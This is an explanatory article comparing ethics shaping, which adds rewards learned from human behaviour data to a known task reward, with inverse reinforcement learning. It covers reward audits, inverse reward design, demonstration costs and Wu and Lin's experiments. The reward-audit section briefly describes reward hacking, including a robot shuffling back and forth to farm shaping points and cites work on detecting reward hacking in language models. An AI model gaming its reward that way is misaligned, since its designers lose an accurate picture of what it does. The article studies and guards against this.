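# Learning human values from behaviour: a known reward plus human data compared with inverse reinforcement learning

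## The problem and the two approaches

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a numerical score, the reward, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that scores well. Problems arise when the reward leaves out something people care about. Suppose a delivery robot loses one point for every step it takes and gains twenty when the parcel arrives, and an injured person lies on the pavement along its route. Stopping to help loses points and earns none, so the better the robot learns its task, the more reliably it drives past. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wu and Lin, 2018) gives the same example, and another in which an agent robs a pharmacy to get a drug. *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think* (McClure, 2026) says that real delivery robots too often do not understand the rules of the road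 or the sidewalk.

Wu and Lin see two obstacles to writing the missing items into the reward by hand. Nobody can list every situation that matters. A supermarket robot alone would need entries for elderly shoppers, lost children and wet floors. The right response also changes with circumstances, so entries that work today may fail later.

Even with a complete list, the designer would have to decide how many points each item is worth. If the customer's door is ten steps away, the delivery robot earns 20 − 10 = 10 points by driving straight there. If helping takes four extra steps, it earns 6. If the designer adds 3 points for helping, the robot still drives past, because stopping to help would earn it only 9. If the designer adds 50, the robot will take a detour of up to 49 steps to find somebody to help.

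The designer can use records of human behaviour instead of the list. One approach is to keep the reward already written for the task and use the records to correct it. The other, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), is to infer the whole reward from the records.

### The basic terms

The *task reward* is a known score, written by the designer, that measures how well the agent does its task. A *norm* is a way of acting that people expect of one another and that the task reward omits, such as helping the injured.

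Reinforcement learning treats the agent's problem as a *Markov decision process*, which has five parts, usually written (S, A, T, R, γ):

- S is the set of states, the situations the agent can be in. For the delivery robot, a state might be its position and what lies next to it.
- A is the set of actions, such as moving one square north or stopping to help.
- T gives the transitions: T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A command to move north might succeed 95% of the time and leave the robot where it was the other 5%.
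- R is the reward, a number for each action in each state. Here it is −1 for a step and +20 for a delivery.
- γ, the discount factor, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a point ten steps away is worth about 0.35 of a point now.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent aims to maximise the expected discounted sum of rewards, Σ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ).

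A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The delivery robot's policy beside an injured person might be to drive on with probability 0.99 and stop with probability 0.01.

*Behaviour data* are records of what people did in given situations, whatever their goal. A *demonstration* is behaviour data from someone doing the task the agent is to learn. If that task is delivering parcels, a courier carrying a parcel down the street gives a demonstration, while a jogger on the same street gives only behaviour data. A designer can use either kind of record to estimate a *human policy*, which predicts what a person would do. For example, if nine in ten recorded passers-by stopped beside an injured person, the estimated probability of stopping is about 0.9.

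*Behavioural cloning* trains a policy to copy recorded actions without using a reward. If the recorded couriers brake at crossings, a robot trained this way will brake there too. Zare, Kebria and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Imitation Learning*, describe the method as ordinary supervised learning from pairs of situations and actions. They say its main weakness is that the agent has not learned how to recover once it drifts into situations the records do not cover.

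*Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For two policies P and Q in the same state, it is the sum, over all actions a, of P(a) log(P(a)/Q(a)), and it is zero when the policies are the same. If P is the robot that drives past with probability 0.99 and Q is a human policy that does so with probability 0.1, the divergence is about 2.2 with natural logarithms. Swapping P and Q gives about 3.8, so any method that uses KL divergence has to specify the order.

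### What goes in and what comes out

| | Known reward plus human data | Inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| The designer supplies | a task reward | the decision process without its reward |
| People supply | behaviour data from any activity | demonstrations of the task |
| The method produces | a policy | a reward, from which reinforcement learning then trains a policy |

With a known reward plus human data, the agent learns its task from the task reward, and the human data only has to show how people act when a norm is at stake. In Wu and Lin's version, the agent earns an extra reward or penalty in certain states where its policy departs from the human one. This is a form of *reward shaping* (adding a term to the reward to steer learning). The designer assumes that the task reward is right for the task and, as Wu and Lin state explicitly, that most human behaviour is ethical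 regardless of the goal.

IRL needs more information from the records, because it has to infer the task and the norms together. If a courier slows down outside a school, the inferred reward has to account for that along with the route, the speed and the handling of the parcel. IRL usually assumes that the demonstrator acted optimally, or nearly so, under some reward. But a courier who stops beside an injured man might value helping or might want a rest, and one observation fits both. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem inherently ill-posed because several rewards can make the same policy optimal.

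Cloning yields a policy directly, but Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, justify learning a reward by citing the field's presupposition that the reward is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A cloned policy records which way the courier turned at each corner of one town, while a reward for prompt delivery and careful driving could train a robot for another town with different streets. However, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) starts from earlier results in which a reward transfers only after experts have demonstrated the task in environments that respond to actions in sufficiently different ways.

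### Where the comparison comes from

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the inverse problem of extracting the reward from observed, optimal behaviour. They wanted to help machines learn skills from practised performers and help scientists find out what reward a natural system is optimising. They worked out the set of all rewards under which a given policy is optimal. This set is large and always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because that reward makes every policy equally good. To choose among these rewards, they suggested preferring those that separate the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse ones.

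Four years later, Abbeel and Ng turned the idea into a training method for designers who cannot write the reward. Their example was highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but they did not believe they could weight these factors reliably. They reported that, in practice, engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. Their algorithm may never find the expert's true reward, but it is guaranteed to produce a policy that does nearly as well as the expert when scored by that unknown reward.

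In a driving test of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), one of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, including one that involved hitting as many other cars as possible. The algorithm reproduced the character of all five, because IRL has no separate standard for rejecting bad behaviour in the demonstrations.

Wu and Lin instead considered a case where the designer can easily write the task reward and only the norms are missing. They argued that, for a shopping robot, it might be hard to record many people inside the supermarket, but easier to record people shopping or wandering in any commercial district. They concluded that their approach is "of much lower cost compared to IRL" because it does not need data from people pursuing the target reward.

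They had other objections to IRL. If only a few people provide the demonstrations, their habits can bias what the agent learns. Demonstrators may not know the best way to do the task. IRL also works poorly for norms that depend on what happened earlier, a point they took from Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz. These are reasons to expect an IRL agent to behave worse even if demonstrations took no effort to collect.

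Wu and Lin argued that their approach costs less than IRL, but they did not measure the difference. In three small simulations, they compared a standard learning algorithm with and without their correction, but did not test an IRL method. They generated all the "human" behaviour artificially, from simple rules with some randomness, so they had no data-collection costs to compare.

Work in the following years did little to supply the missing comparison. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed studies published before January 2024 that use reinforcement learning to produce ethical behaviour. Research teams seldom used the same test settings, and they generally compared their methods with baselines that did not account for ethics, rather than with one another's methods. Such comparisons can show that a correction helps, but not whether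 IRL would have helped as much or with what drawbacks.

### Four kinds of cost

"Cost" in this debate covers at least four things: human data, environment steps, computation and the designer's own work. A method can need little of one and a lot of another, so we name each one separately from here on.

Wu and Lin's argument about the cost of human data concerns the price of a single record, but the total cost also depends on how many records a method needs. A method's *sample complexity* is the number of data points it needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated confidence. An hour of street footage may cost very little, but if only one hour in a thousand shows an injured person, the designer has to collect about a thousand hours to see one response. Demonstrations cost more apiece, and Villin and colleagues consider them costly enough to design a method that needs fewer.

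The number of demonstrations IRL needs depends heavily on the method, so a designer should check which method a figure comes from before rejecting IRL for needing too many. *GRACE* (2025), which adds a language model to IRL, used 8 expert trajectories (recorded runs) per task in BabyAI, a set of simple simulated tasks such as fetching objects and opening doors. Trained on many tasks together, it succeeded 92% of the time. Generative adversarial imitation learning, an older relative of IRL that rewards the agent for behaviour a classifier cannot tell from the expert's, had 2,000 trajectories per task and succeeded 31% of the time.

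An *environment step* is one action that the learning agent takes in the world or in a simulator. Both approaches normally use environment steps because both train a policy by reinforcement learning. IRL tends to use more, because it usually involves proposing a reward, training a policy on it, revising the reward and training again. *A Survey on Imitation Learning for Contact-Rich Tasks in Robotics* (2025) adds that many rewards can explain the same demonstrations, so the agent needs further trial and error to improve its estimate. This trial and error mostly takes time in a simulator, but it can also be dangerous in the real world, as Zare and colleagues point out for autonomous driving and aircraft control.

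Computation is the processing that the method requires, and it does not always rise and fall with the other two. Abbeel and Ng used two minutes of human driving per style, or 1,200 samples at ten a second. Their algorithm then ran for 30 iterations and solved a new reinforcement learning problem in each. It solved these problems directly in a simplified model of the road, so the repetition required more computation but no more driving. The method therefore needs very little human data but many times the computation of a single training run on a known reward.

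The last of the four, the designer's own work, is the hardest to count. If a sound task reward already exists, the known-reward approach requires no work to write one. If not, the designer faces the hand adjustment that Abbeel and Ng describe. Wu and Lin's correction then adds four more numbers to set, two that scale the extra rewards and penalties and two that determine when they apply. IRL removes the need to write a reward, but the designer still has other work to do. For the driving test, Abbeel and Ng chose the 15 features of the road from which the algorithm could build a reward, and they picked the final policies by inspection.

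The designer's work and human data can also substitute for each other. In the same BabyAI comparison, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent trained on the true reward, with no expert trajectories, succeeded 95% of the time across the combined tasks. But someone had to write that reward correctly first, which designers struggle to do for norms such as helping the injured.

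## Checking the task reward and choosing the behaviour data

Before training starts, a designer has to decide whether to trust the task reward and which records of human behaviour to use. A designer who plans to keep the reward and correct it with human data needs to be especially sure of it, because the data only supplies norms. For example, records of how joggers and shoppers behave will not fix a reward that is wrong about deliveries.

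### Auditing the reward

An audit can start by listing what the reward function rewards, what it omits, and how an agent could score well while failing the task. The delivery robot's reward depends on arriving and on taking few steps. It omits any norm about the injured person, and it also omits the condition of the parcel, which is part of the task. A robot that throws the parcel at the door scores as well as one that sets it down.

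The third list takes more imagination. Suppose the designer tries to speed up learning by adding 3 points for every step towards the door. After the usual one-point penalty, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back loses 1. A robot can therefore shuffle back and forth indefinitely, gaining a point every two steps without delivering anything. Deducting 3 points for every step away from the door prevents this.

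*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) turns this kind of scrutiny into eight checks and applies them to published rewards for self-driving cars. In one check, the designer picks two outcomes that everybody would rank the same way and calculates the score of each. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives well for half its journey and then crashes. Of the nine rewards they could test this way, seven gave the crash the higher score.

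The delivery robot's reward passes this check. Staying put scores 0, and crashing five steps into a ten-step trip scores −5. But the reward does badly on another of the eight checks, which measures how much risk it allows. A successful trip scores 10, so if the robot succeeds with probability p, setting out is worth 10p − 5(1 − p) on average. This is above zero whenever p is more than one third, so setting out scores higher on average than staying put even if the robot crashes on almost two trips in three. To make the robot set out only if it would crash on fewer than one trip in 10,000, the designer would have to deduct about 100,000 points per crash.

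The published driving rewards were also far too tolerant. By Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, none of the nine required safer driving than that of a drunk American aged 16 or 17, and the strictest would have accepted 2,000 times as many crashes. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.)

Some other checks concern how designers build the reward. Penalising both collisions and repair bills counts the same damage twice. A penalty on lane changes, added because good drivers make few of them, discourages the car from moving over for a pedestrian. Knox and colleagues found rewards for supposedly good technique, rather than good outcomes, in 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed. They recommend keeping any such shaping term separate from the true reward and reporting the agent's score with and without it. The same advice applies to a correction learned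 from human data, because the designer can't tell from a combined score whether the agent got better at deliveries or only earned more reward for considerate behaviour.

All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned the reward by trial and error, adjusting its values after watching what the trained agent did. A reward tuned this way may work only with the algorithm, training time and test setting that the team used.

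Designers can quantify the ranking check with a coefficient that Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. It measures how closely a reward's ranking of behaviours matches a person's. In a study with 11 practitioners, participants picked a reward that trained a good policy 41% more often when they had access to the coefficient. Reward design was still slow with the coefficient. In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), participants who used it to tune rewards went through 40 rounds of revision.

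The audit has to continue during training, because an agent that finds a loophole gets a higher score, and most designers watch the score. *What Broke & Why* (2026) therefore recommends logging every run in full and reading what the agent did. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises auditors of language models to read more than the latest high-scoring outputs.

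### Treating the written reward as evidence

An audit finds only the omissions somebody thinks to look for. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the true reward is too complex to write down exactly, so the agent always works from an approximation. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed an agent that accounts for this by treating the written reward as evidence about the reward the designer intended, and by considering which situations she had in mind when she wrote it.

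"Inverse Reward Design" assumes that a designer tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment. The probability that she writes a particular reward is proportional to exp(βV). V is the score that the resulting training behaviour gets under the reward she intends, and a higher β means she is better at writing rewards. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to infer the intended reward from the written one.

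Suppose the delivery robot's designer also deducts 4 points for crossing a lawn. On her training map, the robot can reach the door in 12 steps by the pavement or 10 steps across a lawn. Neither the map nor her reward includes wet cement. For simplicity, assume she could have intended any of three rewards, all equally likely at the outset, and could have written any of them.

| Intended reward | Score by pavement | Score across lawn | Probability given what she wrote |
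|---|---|---|---|
| A: lawn costs 4, cement costs nothing (as written) | 8 | 6 | 45% |
| B: lawn costs 4, cement costs 10 | 8 | 6 | 45% |
| C: neither costs anything | 8 | 10 | 10% |

Writing A or B sends the robot along the pavement, and writing C sends it across the lawn. With β = 1, a designer who intends A writes A with probability e⁸/(e⁸ + e⁸ + e⁶), or about 0.47, and a designer who intends B writes A with the same probability. A designer who intends C writes A with probability e⁸/(e⁸ + e⁸ + e¹⁰), or about 0.11. Dividing each of these three probabilities by their sum gives the last column.

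The agent can nearly rule out C, because a designer who did not mind lawns would probably not have written a reward that avoids them. It cannot tell A from B, however skilled the designer, because both give the same scores on any map without cement.

Now the robot meets wet cement on a real street. Going straight across takes 11 steps and scores 9 under A or C, but −1 under B. A detour takes 16 steps and scores 4 under all three. The average score for crossing is about 4.5, so a robot that maximised the average would drive into the cement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had their robot choose the route with the highest worst-case score, which here is the detour.

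*Inverse Reward Design* tested its method in simulated grids. The training maps contained dirt and grass, and 5% of each test map was lava, which the written reward ignored. When the robot could identify each type of terrain, it reliably avoided the lava. It did worse when the written reward depended on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to explain behaviour based on those labels using a reward that was a weighted sum of raw sensor readings, which made the intended reward harder to infer. A program supplied the faulty rewards, so the experiments do not show whether real designers make the mistakes that the method assumes.

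Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this caution also makes the robot avoid good things it has not seen before, such as a pot of gold. This is a serious limit for norms. If the training map had no injured people, an injured person is as unfamiliar to the robot as wet cement, and it will tend to steer around him. Inverse reward design can show that the designer never considered the situation, but she still needs human data or a rule of her own to make the robot stop and help.

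### What demonstrations cost

Robot demonstrations often come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through the task. *PyRUA-DataFarm* (2026) estimates that the labour costs about $290 per usable hour of data in North America, with a range of $190 to $520 depending on the assumptions. The estimate comes from a calculation made with the language model Claude Opus 5.5, not from records of wages paid, and it excludes the robot, the venue and the setup.

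The time per demonstration varies widely:

- In *Real2Sem2Real* (2026), each one took about 48 seconds, including resetting the scene, so 150 took about two hours.
- In *LEGS* (2026), an operator needed an hour and a half for 50, or just under two minutes each.
- In *Zetta-RSR* (2026), two operators spent 64 person-hours on 600, or about six and a half minutes each.

The tasks and the accounting both differed. The *Zetta-RSR* total includes preparation and breaks, and the 64 person-hours produced only 24 hours of recordings. At $290 per usable hour, those recordings would cost about $7,000 in labour. That is a real expense but hardly prohibitive for a company building a robot, and some IRL methods need far fewer than 600 demonstrations.

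Controlling the robot takes up much of the recording time. When people do the same tasks with their own hands, recording is 2.57 to 5.33 times faster, depending on the task, in *RoboPaint* (2026) and 5.4 times faster on average in *Duet* (2026). *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) reports about 14 minutes of demonstration per person-hour by teleoperation and about 45 minutes by filming people directly. These films are still demonstrations, because the people in them are doing the task. A designer can save a lot of time this way without turning to general behaviour data, but she then needs a way to translate human movements into the robot's.

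The choice of demonstrators also matters. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) compares policies cloned from two better and two worse teleoperators. The policies trained on the worse operators' demonstrations took longer to finish, and pooling data from all four operators increased the number of demonstrations needed. A designer may therefore want a few good operators to teach a skill, but she wants many ordinary people to teach norms, so that the system doesn't learn one person's habits as a shared rule. This difference seems a better reason to use two separate sources than the price of either.

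### What general records contain

Driving is unusually well recorded. *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* (Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues, 2024) lists 11 datasets, ranging from 10 hours of drone footage to 1,667 hours of data from sensors on cars. Ten are open to outside users. SHRP2, an American study, is larger still, with over 5.5 million trips by 3,542 drivers, according to *The Impact of Line-of-Sight and Connected Vehicle Technology*.

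Data from many people can still lack variety. The SHRP2 drivers came from six sites in one country. In *SinD 2.0*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) criticise many driving datasets for covering a single city or a few sites in one region. Their own dataset tracks about 53,000 road users, filmed by drone at six junctions in four Chinese cities.

Whether these records count as demonstrations depends on the task. They are general behaviour data for a pavement robot, but demonstrations for a self-driving car, because the people in them are driving. Since the designer can download these demonstrations, Wu and Lin's argument that general data is cheaper is weak for ordinary driving. It is stronger for a task that few people do, or that nobody has had a reason to film.

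| | Demonstrations of the task | General behaviour data |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | the designer often has to commission them | often exists already for roads and other public places |
| Price | hundreds of dollars per usable hour by teleoperation, less if people use their own hands | little to obtain, but filtering and labelling take work |
| People | often a few trained operators | sometimes thousands, but often from few places |
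| Situations where norms matter | the designer can stage them | only those that happened to occur |

Behaviour data needs careful filtering. In one dataset, Kurenkov and colleagues found cars apparently travelling at almost 100 metres per second (360 kilometres an hour), which they put down to noise. A human policy estimated from the unfiltered data would include those speeds.

### Is most human behaviour ethical?

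Wu and Lin's experiments could not test their assumption that most people behave ethically, because they wrote it into their simulated people. In a task where a robot crosses a room to fetch milk, for example, the simulated people avoided stepping on quiet babies with probability 0.95.

Real drivers keep to the speed limit much less consistently. In Great Britain in 2024, 43% of cars exceeded the limit on 30 mph roads, 44% on motorways and 9% on single carriageways with the national speed limit, according to the Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain*. These figures are for free-flowing traffic, measured away from junctions, sharp bends and speed cameras, according to the department's *Accredited official statistics*, so the rate across the whole network could be different.

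Other studies give much higher figures because they count people instead of moments. *Using SHRP2 naturalistic driving data to examine driver speeding behavior* covers up to 100 trips by each of 2,910 drivers, 99.8% of whom sped at least once. In a survey published by the Colorado Department of Transportation, *Most Coloradans speed on highways, new CDOT report says* (2026), 73% said they speed on main highways at least some of the time. But a driver who speeds once in 100 trips counts fully in such figures while adding almost no speeding to the human policy. The share of people who break the rule in a given situation is more useful to a designer.

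By that measure, small breaches are common and serious ones are rare. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues, 2022) analysed recordings from six American cities, leaving out cars in slow traffic. Drivers kept strictly to the speed limit more than 60% of the time, and severe speeding was extremely rare. Just over half of drivers always kept a three-second gap from the car in front. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) reports that about one in four lane changes in German and Chinese recordings left too little room for the car behind. More dangerous behaviour was much less common. In the four datasets that Kurenkov and colleagues examined, at most 0.42% of road users came within two seconds of a collision, and at most 0.12% were flagged for passing too close to a pedestrian at a crossing.

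So the assumption looks sound for running people over but weak for speeding. Wu and Lin's correction penalises only actions that people almost never take and rewards only actions that they take very often. With 43% of cars over the limit, it would probably do nothing about speed, and an agent that gains points by speeding would keep speeding. A designer who needs the agent to obey the speed limit should write that rule herself.

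The drivers may not be violating a norm. Bogdoll and colleagues say that people accept slight bending of traffic rules, and that a car that keeps rigidly to the limit can disturb the traffic around it. Behaviour data records what people do and tolerate, which may differ from what the law requires. Behaviour also differs between countries, and a robot trained on one country's streets will keep that country's habits when it is used elsewhere. *Kaahaajat*, a study of Finnish attitudes to speeding, reports that 73% of Finnish drivers surveyed said they had exceeded the limit in a built-up area in the past 30 days, compared with 54% in Sweden and 42% across 12 African countries.

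### Rare situations and unusual actions

The most important norms often concern emergencies, which even a large dataset may not contain. If an injured person appears on average once in every 10,000 hours of footage, and the appearances are independent, the chance that 1,667 hours contain none is e^(−0.1667), or about 85%. If there is one, the designer has only one driver's response to learn from, and if that driver was late for work and drove on, the only evidence is of someone driving on.

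More data helps, but slowly. An event that happens once in 100,000 trips would appear about 55 times in SHRP2's 5.5 million trips. Those 55 cases would be enough to estimate the share of drivers who stop to within about 13 percentage points either way, but too few to tell whether drivers behave differently at night or when somebody else is already helping.

A dataset's count of dangerous events can mislead. Li and colleagues note that near-misses and aggressive manoeuvres are very rare in ordinary traffic, yet they extracted 32,682 "safety-critical events" from 22.8 hours of footage. They counted pairs of road users who were within three seconds of colliding, or who crossed the same spot within three seconds of each other. This happens all the time at a busy junction, usually without injury. A designer who wants to know how people treat the injured therefore has to search for cases where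 someone is injured, or stage one and record what volunteers do.

Rarity causes another problem when a method treats unusual actions as wrong, as Wu and Lin's correction does. Joggers hardly ever walk up to a stranger's door and leave a parcel, so a correction based on records of joggers could penalise the delivery itself. Their behaviour isn't evidence that approaching the door is wrong, because they had no reason to approach it. Rarity counts as evidence only if the people in the records had both the opportunity and some motive to take the action. Before training, the designer can list the actions the correction would penalise most and ask people whether they object to them.

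### A checklist before training

A designer who keeps the task reward should be able to confirm that:

- the reward ranks obvious cases as people would, including doing nothing and failing halfway;
- it tolerates no more risk than she would accept;
- logged runs show no way to score well while failing the task;
- what it omits are norms, and not parts of the task;
- the agent has a safe default, such as stopping or asking, for situations she did not consider when writing it.

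Whichever approach she takes, the behaviour data should meet these conditions:

- It contains enough responses to each situation that matters, counted by situation and not by hours of footage.
- Most people in those situations acted as she wants the agent to act. Where they did not, she has written the rule herself.
- The people come from places like those where the agent will work.
- She has removed sensor errors.

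General behaviour data used to correct a reward must also come from people who had a reason and an opportunity to do what the agent might do. For IRL, the demonstrators must have done the task well and respected the norms while doing it. The features IRL uses to build the reward must also include whatever the norms depend on. For example, an algorithm with no feature for injured people cannot learn that drivers stop for them.

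## Adding rewards and penalties learned from human behaviour

A designer with a sound task reward and suitable behaviour data can combine them by giving the agent extra points for acting as people do, and deducting points when it does something people avoid. Wu and Lin call their version of this *ethics shaping*. It has four steps:

1. Count how often people took each action in each state.
2. Turn the counts into a human policy.
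3. Compare the human policy with the agent's current policy.
4. Add a bonus, a penalty or nothing to the task reward for the agent's latest action.

The last two steps repeat throughout training, because the agent's policy keeps changing.

### From counts to a human policy

Suppose eight people are recorded where four paths meet in a park. Six go north, two go east, and nobody goes south or west. Wu and Lin estimate the human policy with a formula from *Policy Shaping*, by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, rather than simply using the observed proportions of 75% north and 25% east.

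Griffith and colleagues wanted an agent to learn from a person who watches it and labels its actions "right" or "wrong". Let Δ(s, a) be the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels for action a in state s. The probability that a is the best action is then

Pr(a|s) ∝ C^Δ(s, a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ(s, j) over all other actions j)

C is the probability that a label is correct. The formula assumes that each state has exactly one best action. If north is the best action, each "right" label for north is correct and has probability C, while each "right" label for another direction is a mistake and has probability 1 − C.

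Wu and Lin have no labels, only records of what people did, so they count each recorded action as a "right" label. To make up for the missing "wrong" labels, they subtract the average count in each state. In the park the average is 2, so 6, 2, 0 and 0 become 4, 0, −2 and −2. These add up to zero, which means that the counts for the other actions always add up to −Δ(s, a), and the formula reduces to

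Pr(a|s) ∝ (C/(1 − C))^Δ(s, a)

Each extra observation therefore multiplies the odds of an action by C/(1 − C). Wu and Lin set C to 0.95, which makes the multiplier 19. (Subtracting the average simplifies the algebra but doesn't affect the result, because only the differences between counts matter.)

| Direction | People | Plain share | Formula, C = 0.95 | Formula, C = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
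| North | 6 | 75% | 99.9992% | 49% |
| East | 2 | 25% | 0.0008% | 22% |
| South | 0 | 0% | 0.000002% | 15% |
| West | 0 | 0% | 0.000002% | 15% |

With C at 0.95, the human policy is almost certain to go north, although a quarter of the people went east. A larger sample makes this mismatch worse. If 501 of 1,000 people turn left at a fork and 499 turn right, the formula gives odds of 19² = 361 to 1 for turning left.

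This assumption is reasonable when a teacher points out the single best move in a game. Griffith and colleagues adjusted their games to fit it by deducting 10 points from all but one of the best actions in any state that had several. But norms usually allow several actions; for example, no norm requires people in a park to go north.

The formula also matters for speeding. With 43% of cars over the limit, ethics shaping would ignore speeding only if the designer used plain shares. If 43 of 100 recorded drivers in some state exceed the limit, the formula makes keeping to the limit almost certain, and the agent loses points for speeding. If eight more of the 100 exceed it, bringing the total to 51, the agent gains points for speeding.

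Lowering C only delays the problem. At C = 0.55 the multiplier is about 1.2, which gives the moderate figures in the last column. But with ten times as many people in the same proportions, the odds of north over east are about 3,000 to 1. At C = 0.5 the multiplier is 1 and the data has no effect.

To estimate how common each action is, a designer can use plain shares, adding one imaginary observation to every count so that no probability is exactly zero. For the park, the shares are then 58%, 25%, 8% and 8%. With four actions, the share of an action nobody took falls below 5% only once the state has at least 17 records.

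### From the human policy to a bonus or penalty

Wu and Lin train their agent with SARSA, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate, Q(s, a), of the future reward from taking action a in state s. To compare the agent with people, they convert these estimates into probabilities proportional to e^(Q(s, a)/τ). A lower value of τ, called the temperature, makes the probabilities favour the action with the highest estimate more strongly.

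Let D be the KL divergence between the two policies in the current state, with the agent's policy first. After each action a, the correction is:

- **a penalty** of c_n × D, if the agent is more likely than people to take a, and the human probability of a is below a threshold τ_n;
- **a bonus** of c_p × D, if the agent is less likely than people to take a, and the human probability of a is above a threshold τ_p;
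- **nothing** in all other cases.

The penalty applies to acts such as cutting into a queue, and the bonus applies to acts such as helping an injured person. The designer sets τ_n close to zero and τ_p high, so that the correction applies only where nearly everyone agrees. Wu and Lin don't give the values they used. The scales c_n and c_p determine how much weight a norm gets relative to the task.

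Suppose an untrained robot in the park chooses each direction with probability 25%. With the human policy for C = 0.95, D is about 10.4. If both scales are 1, τ_n is 0.05 and τ_p is 0.9, the robot gains 10.4 points for going north and loses 10.4 for going in any other direction. If a delivery earns 20 points and each step loses one, the penalty for a single move in the park in any direction other than north is about half the reward for a delivery.

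Suppose the customer lives to the south. The robot loses 10.4 points for heading towards the door, because none of the eight walkers happened to go that way. It loses the same amount for going east, because D measures disagreement over the whole state rather than over one action. As with the joggers who never deliver parcels, the correction treats people's lack of a reason to go to the door as disapproval of going there.

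Scheutz and Little make a similar assumption in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent watches others do its task and treats every action that nobody took in a given state as forbidden. They acknowledge that some of these actions may only be inefficient. Wrongly forbidding those actions does less damage than in the jogger example, where the people observed are not doing the agent's task, because their agent can always finish by doing what one of the demonstrators did. If demonstrators take two different actions in the same state, Scheutz and Little treat both as permitted, so their agent could go east in the park.

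The correction also shrinks as the agent complies. Once the robot goes north 97% of the time and in each other direction 1% of the time, D falls to about 0.3, and going north is worth only about 0.6 points more than going south. If south saves two steps, the robot does better by going south again, and as it does so more often, the penalty grows back. Training may settle somewhere in between, but Wu and Lin do not prove that it does. This may be acceptable for a mild courtesy, but the designer needs a constraint for an act the robot must never commit.

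### The three experiments

In each of their three simulations, Wu and Lin compared SARSA with and without the correction.

In the first experiment, a robot crosses a room of 10 by 10 squares to reach some milk in the opposite corner. It earns 20 points for reaching the milk and loses one point for each move that doesn't reach it. The room contains 16 babies, five of them crying. Moving onto a baby's square comforts a crying baby but hurts a quiet one, and the task reward includes neither effect. The simulated people wandered at random, except that they avoided quiet babies and went to adjacent crying ones, with probability 0.95 in both cases. Averaged over 1,000 runs, the corrected agent hurt fewer babies and comforted more than the uncorrected one. In a separate set of 150 runs, the correction made no significant difference to how quickly the agent learned to fetch the milk.

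This was an easy test because the robot gave up very little by obeying the norms. The shortest route takes 18 steps, and there are 48,620 routes of that length, so the correction could achieve much of its effect by steering the robot towards the better ones.

The other two tests used a simulated road similar to the one in Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment. The agent could stay in its lane or move to a neighbouring one. It lost 20 points for a collision and gained half a point for driving straight. In the second test, injured cats lay in some lanes, and the simulated people prioritised avoiding cats over avoiding other cars. Over 150 runs, the corrected agent hit significantly fewer cats, with no significant difference in task reward or collisions.

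In the third test, elderly people with dementia were stranded in the traffic, and the agent rescued them by driving through their positions, which took no time. Rescuing people conflicts more with the driving task than avoiding cats does, because the agent can get around a cat in several ways but can reach a person in only one. Over 150 runs, the corrected agent rescued significantly more people than the uncorrected one and had about as many collisions. Its task reward was slightly lower, which Wu and Lin attribute to the extra lane changes.

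In the milk test, the agent comforted more babies than the simulated people did. The people helped only when they happened to be next to a crying baby, while the agent learned to plan a route past several. Wu and Lin count this as an advantage over copying people. Seeking out people to help can also be a drawback, as with the delivery robot that takes a 49-step detour to find someone.

These experiments show only that the correction can recover simple rules from artificial data that follows them.

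The simulated people were also in the same room as the robot, with the same babies, so every record applied directly to a state the robot could visit. This matters because the method counts actions separately in each state. Footage of a shopping street contains none of a supermarket's states, so to use it in a supermarket, the designer has to describe both places in the same terms, such as the distance to the nearest person and whether that person has fallen. The driving tests did something similar by recording the distance to the nearest car and the nearest cat in each lane, but the designer had to decide to include cats. Designers using IRL also have to choose what to include, so ethics shaping does not save them this work.

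Wu and Lin report each algorithm at its best settings, including the scales c_n and c_p, but do not say how they weighed task reward against harm when choosing those settings. A designer can count the babies hurt at each setting in a simulator, but she would need another way to measure violations in a real task, and she may have no way to measure violations of norms she has not thought of.

None of the tests included an IRL method, so the claimed saving remains unmeasured. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm for a similar road would have been an obvious comparison. Scheutz and Little did time one method, maximum entropy IRL, on finding the baskets in a simulated supermarket with 437 possible positions. It recovered a reward close to the true one but took about 50 hours. That figure is the computing time for one implementation and doesn't measure how much human data the method needs.

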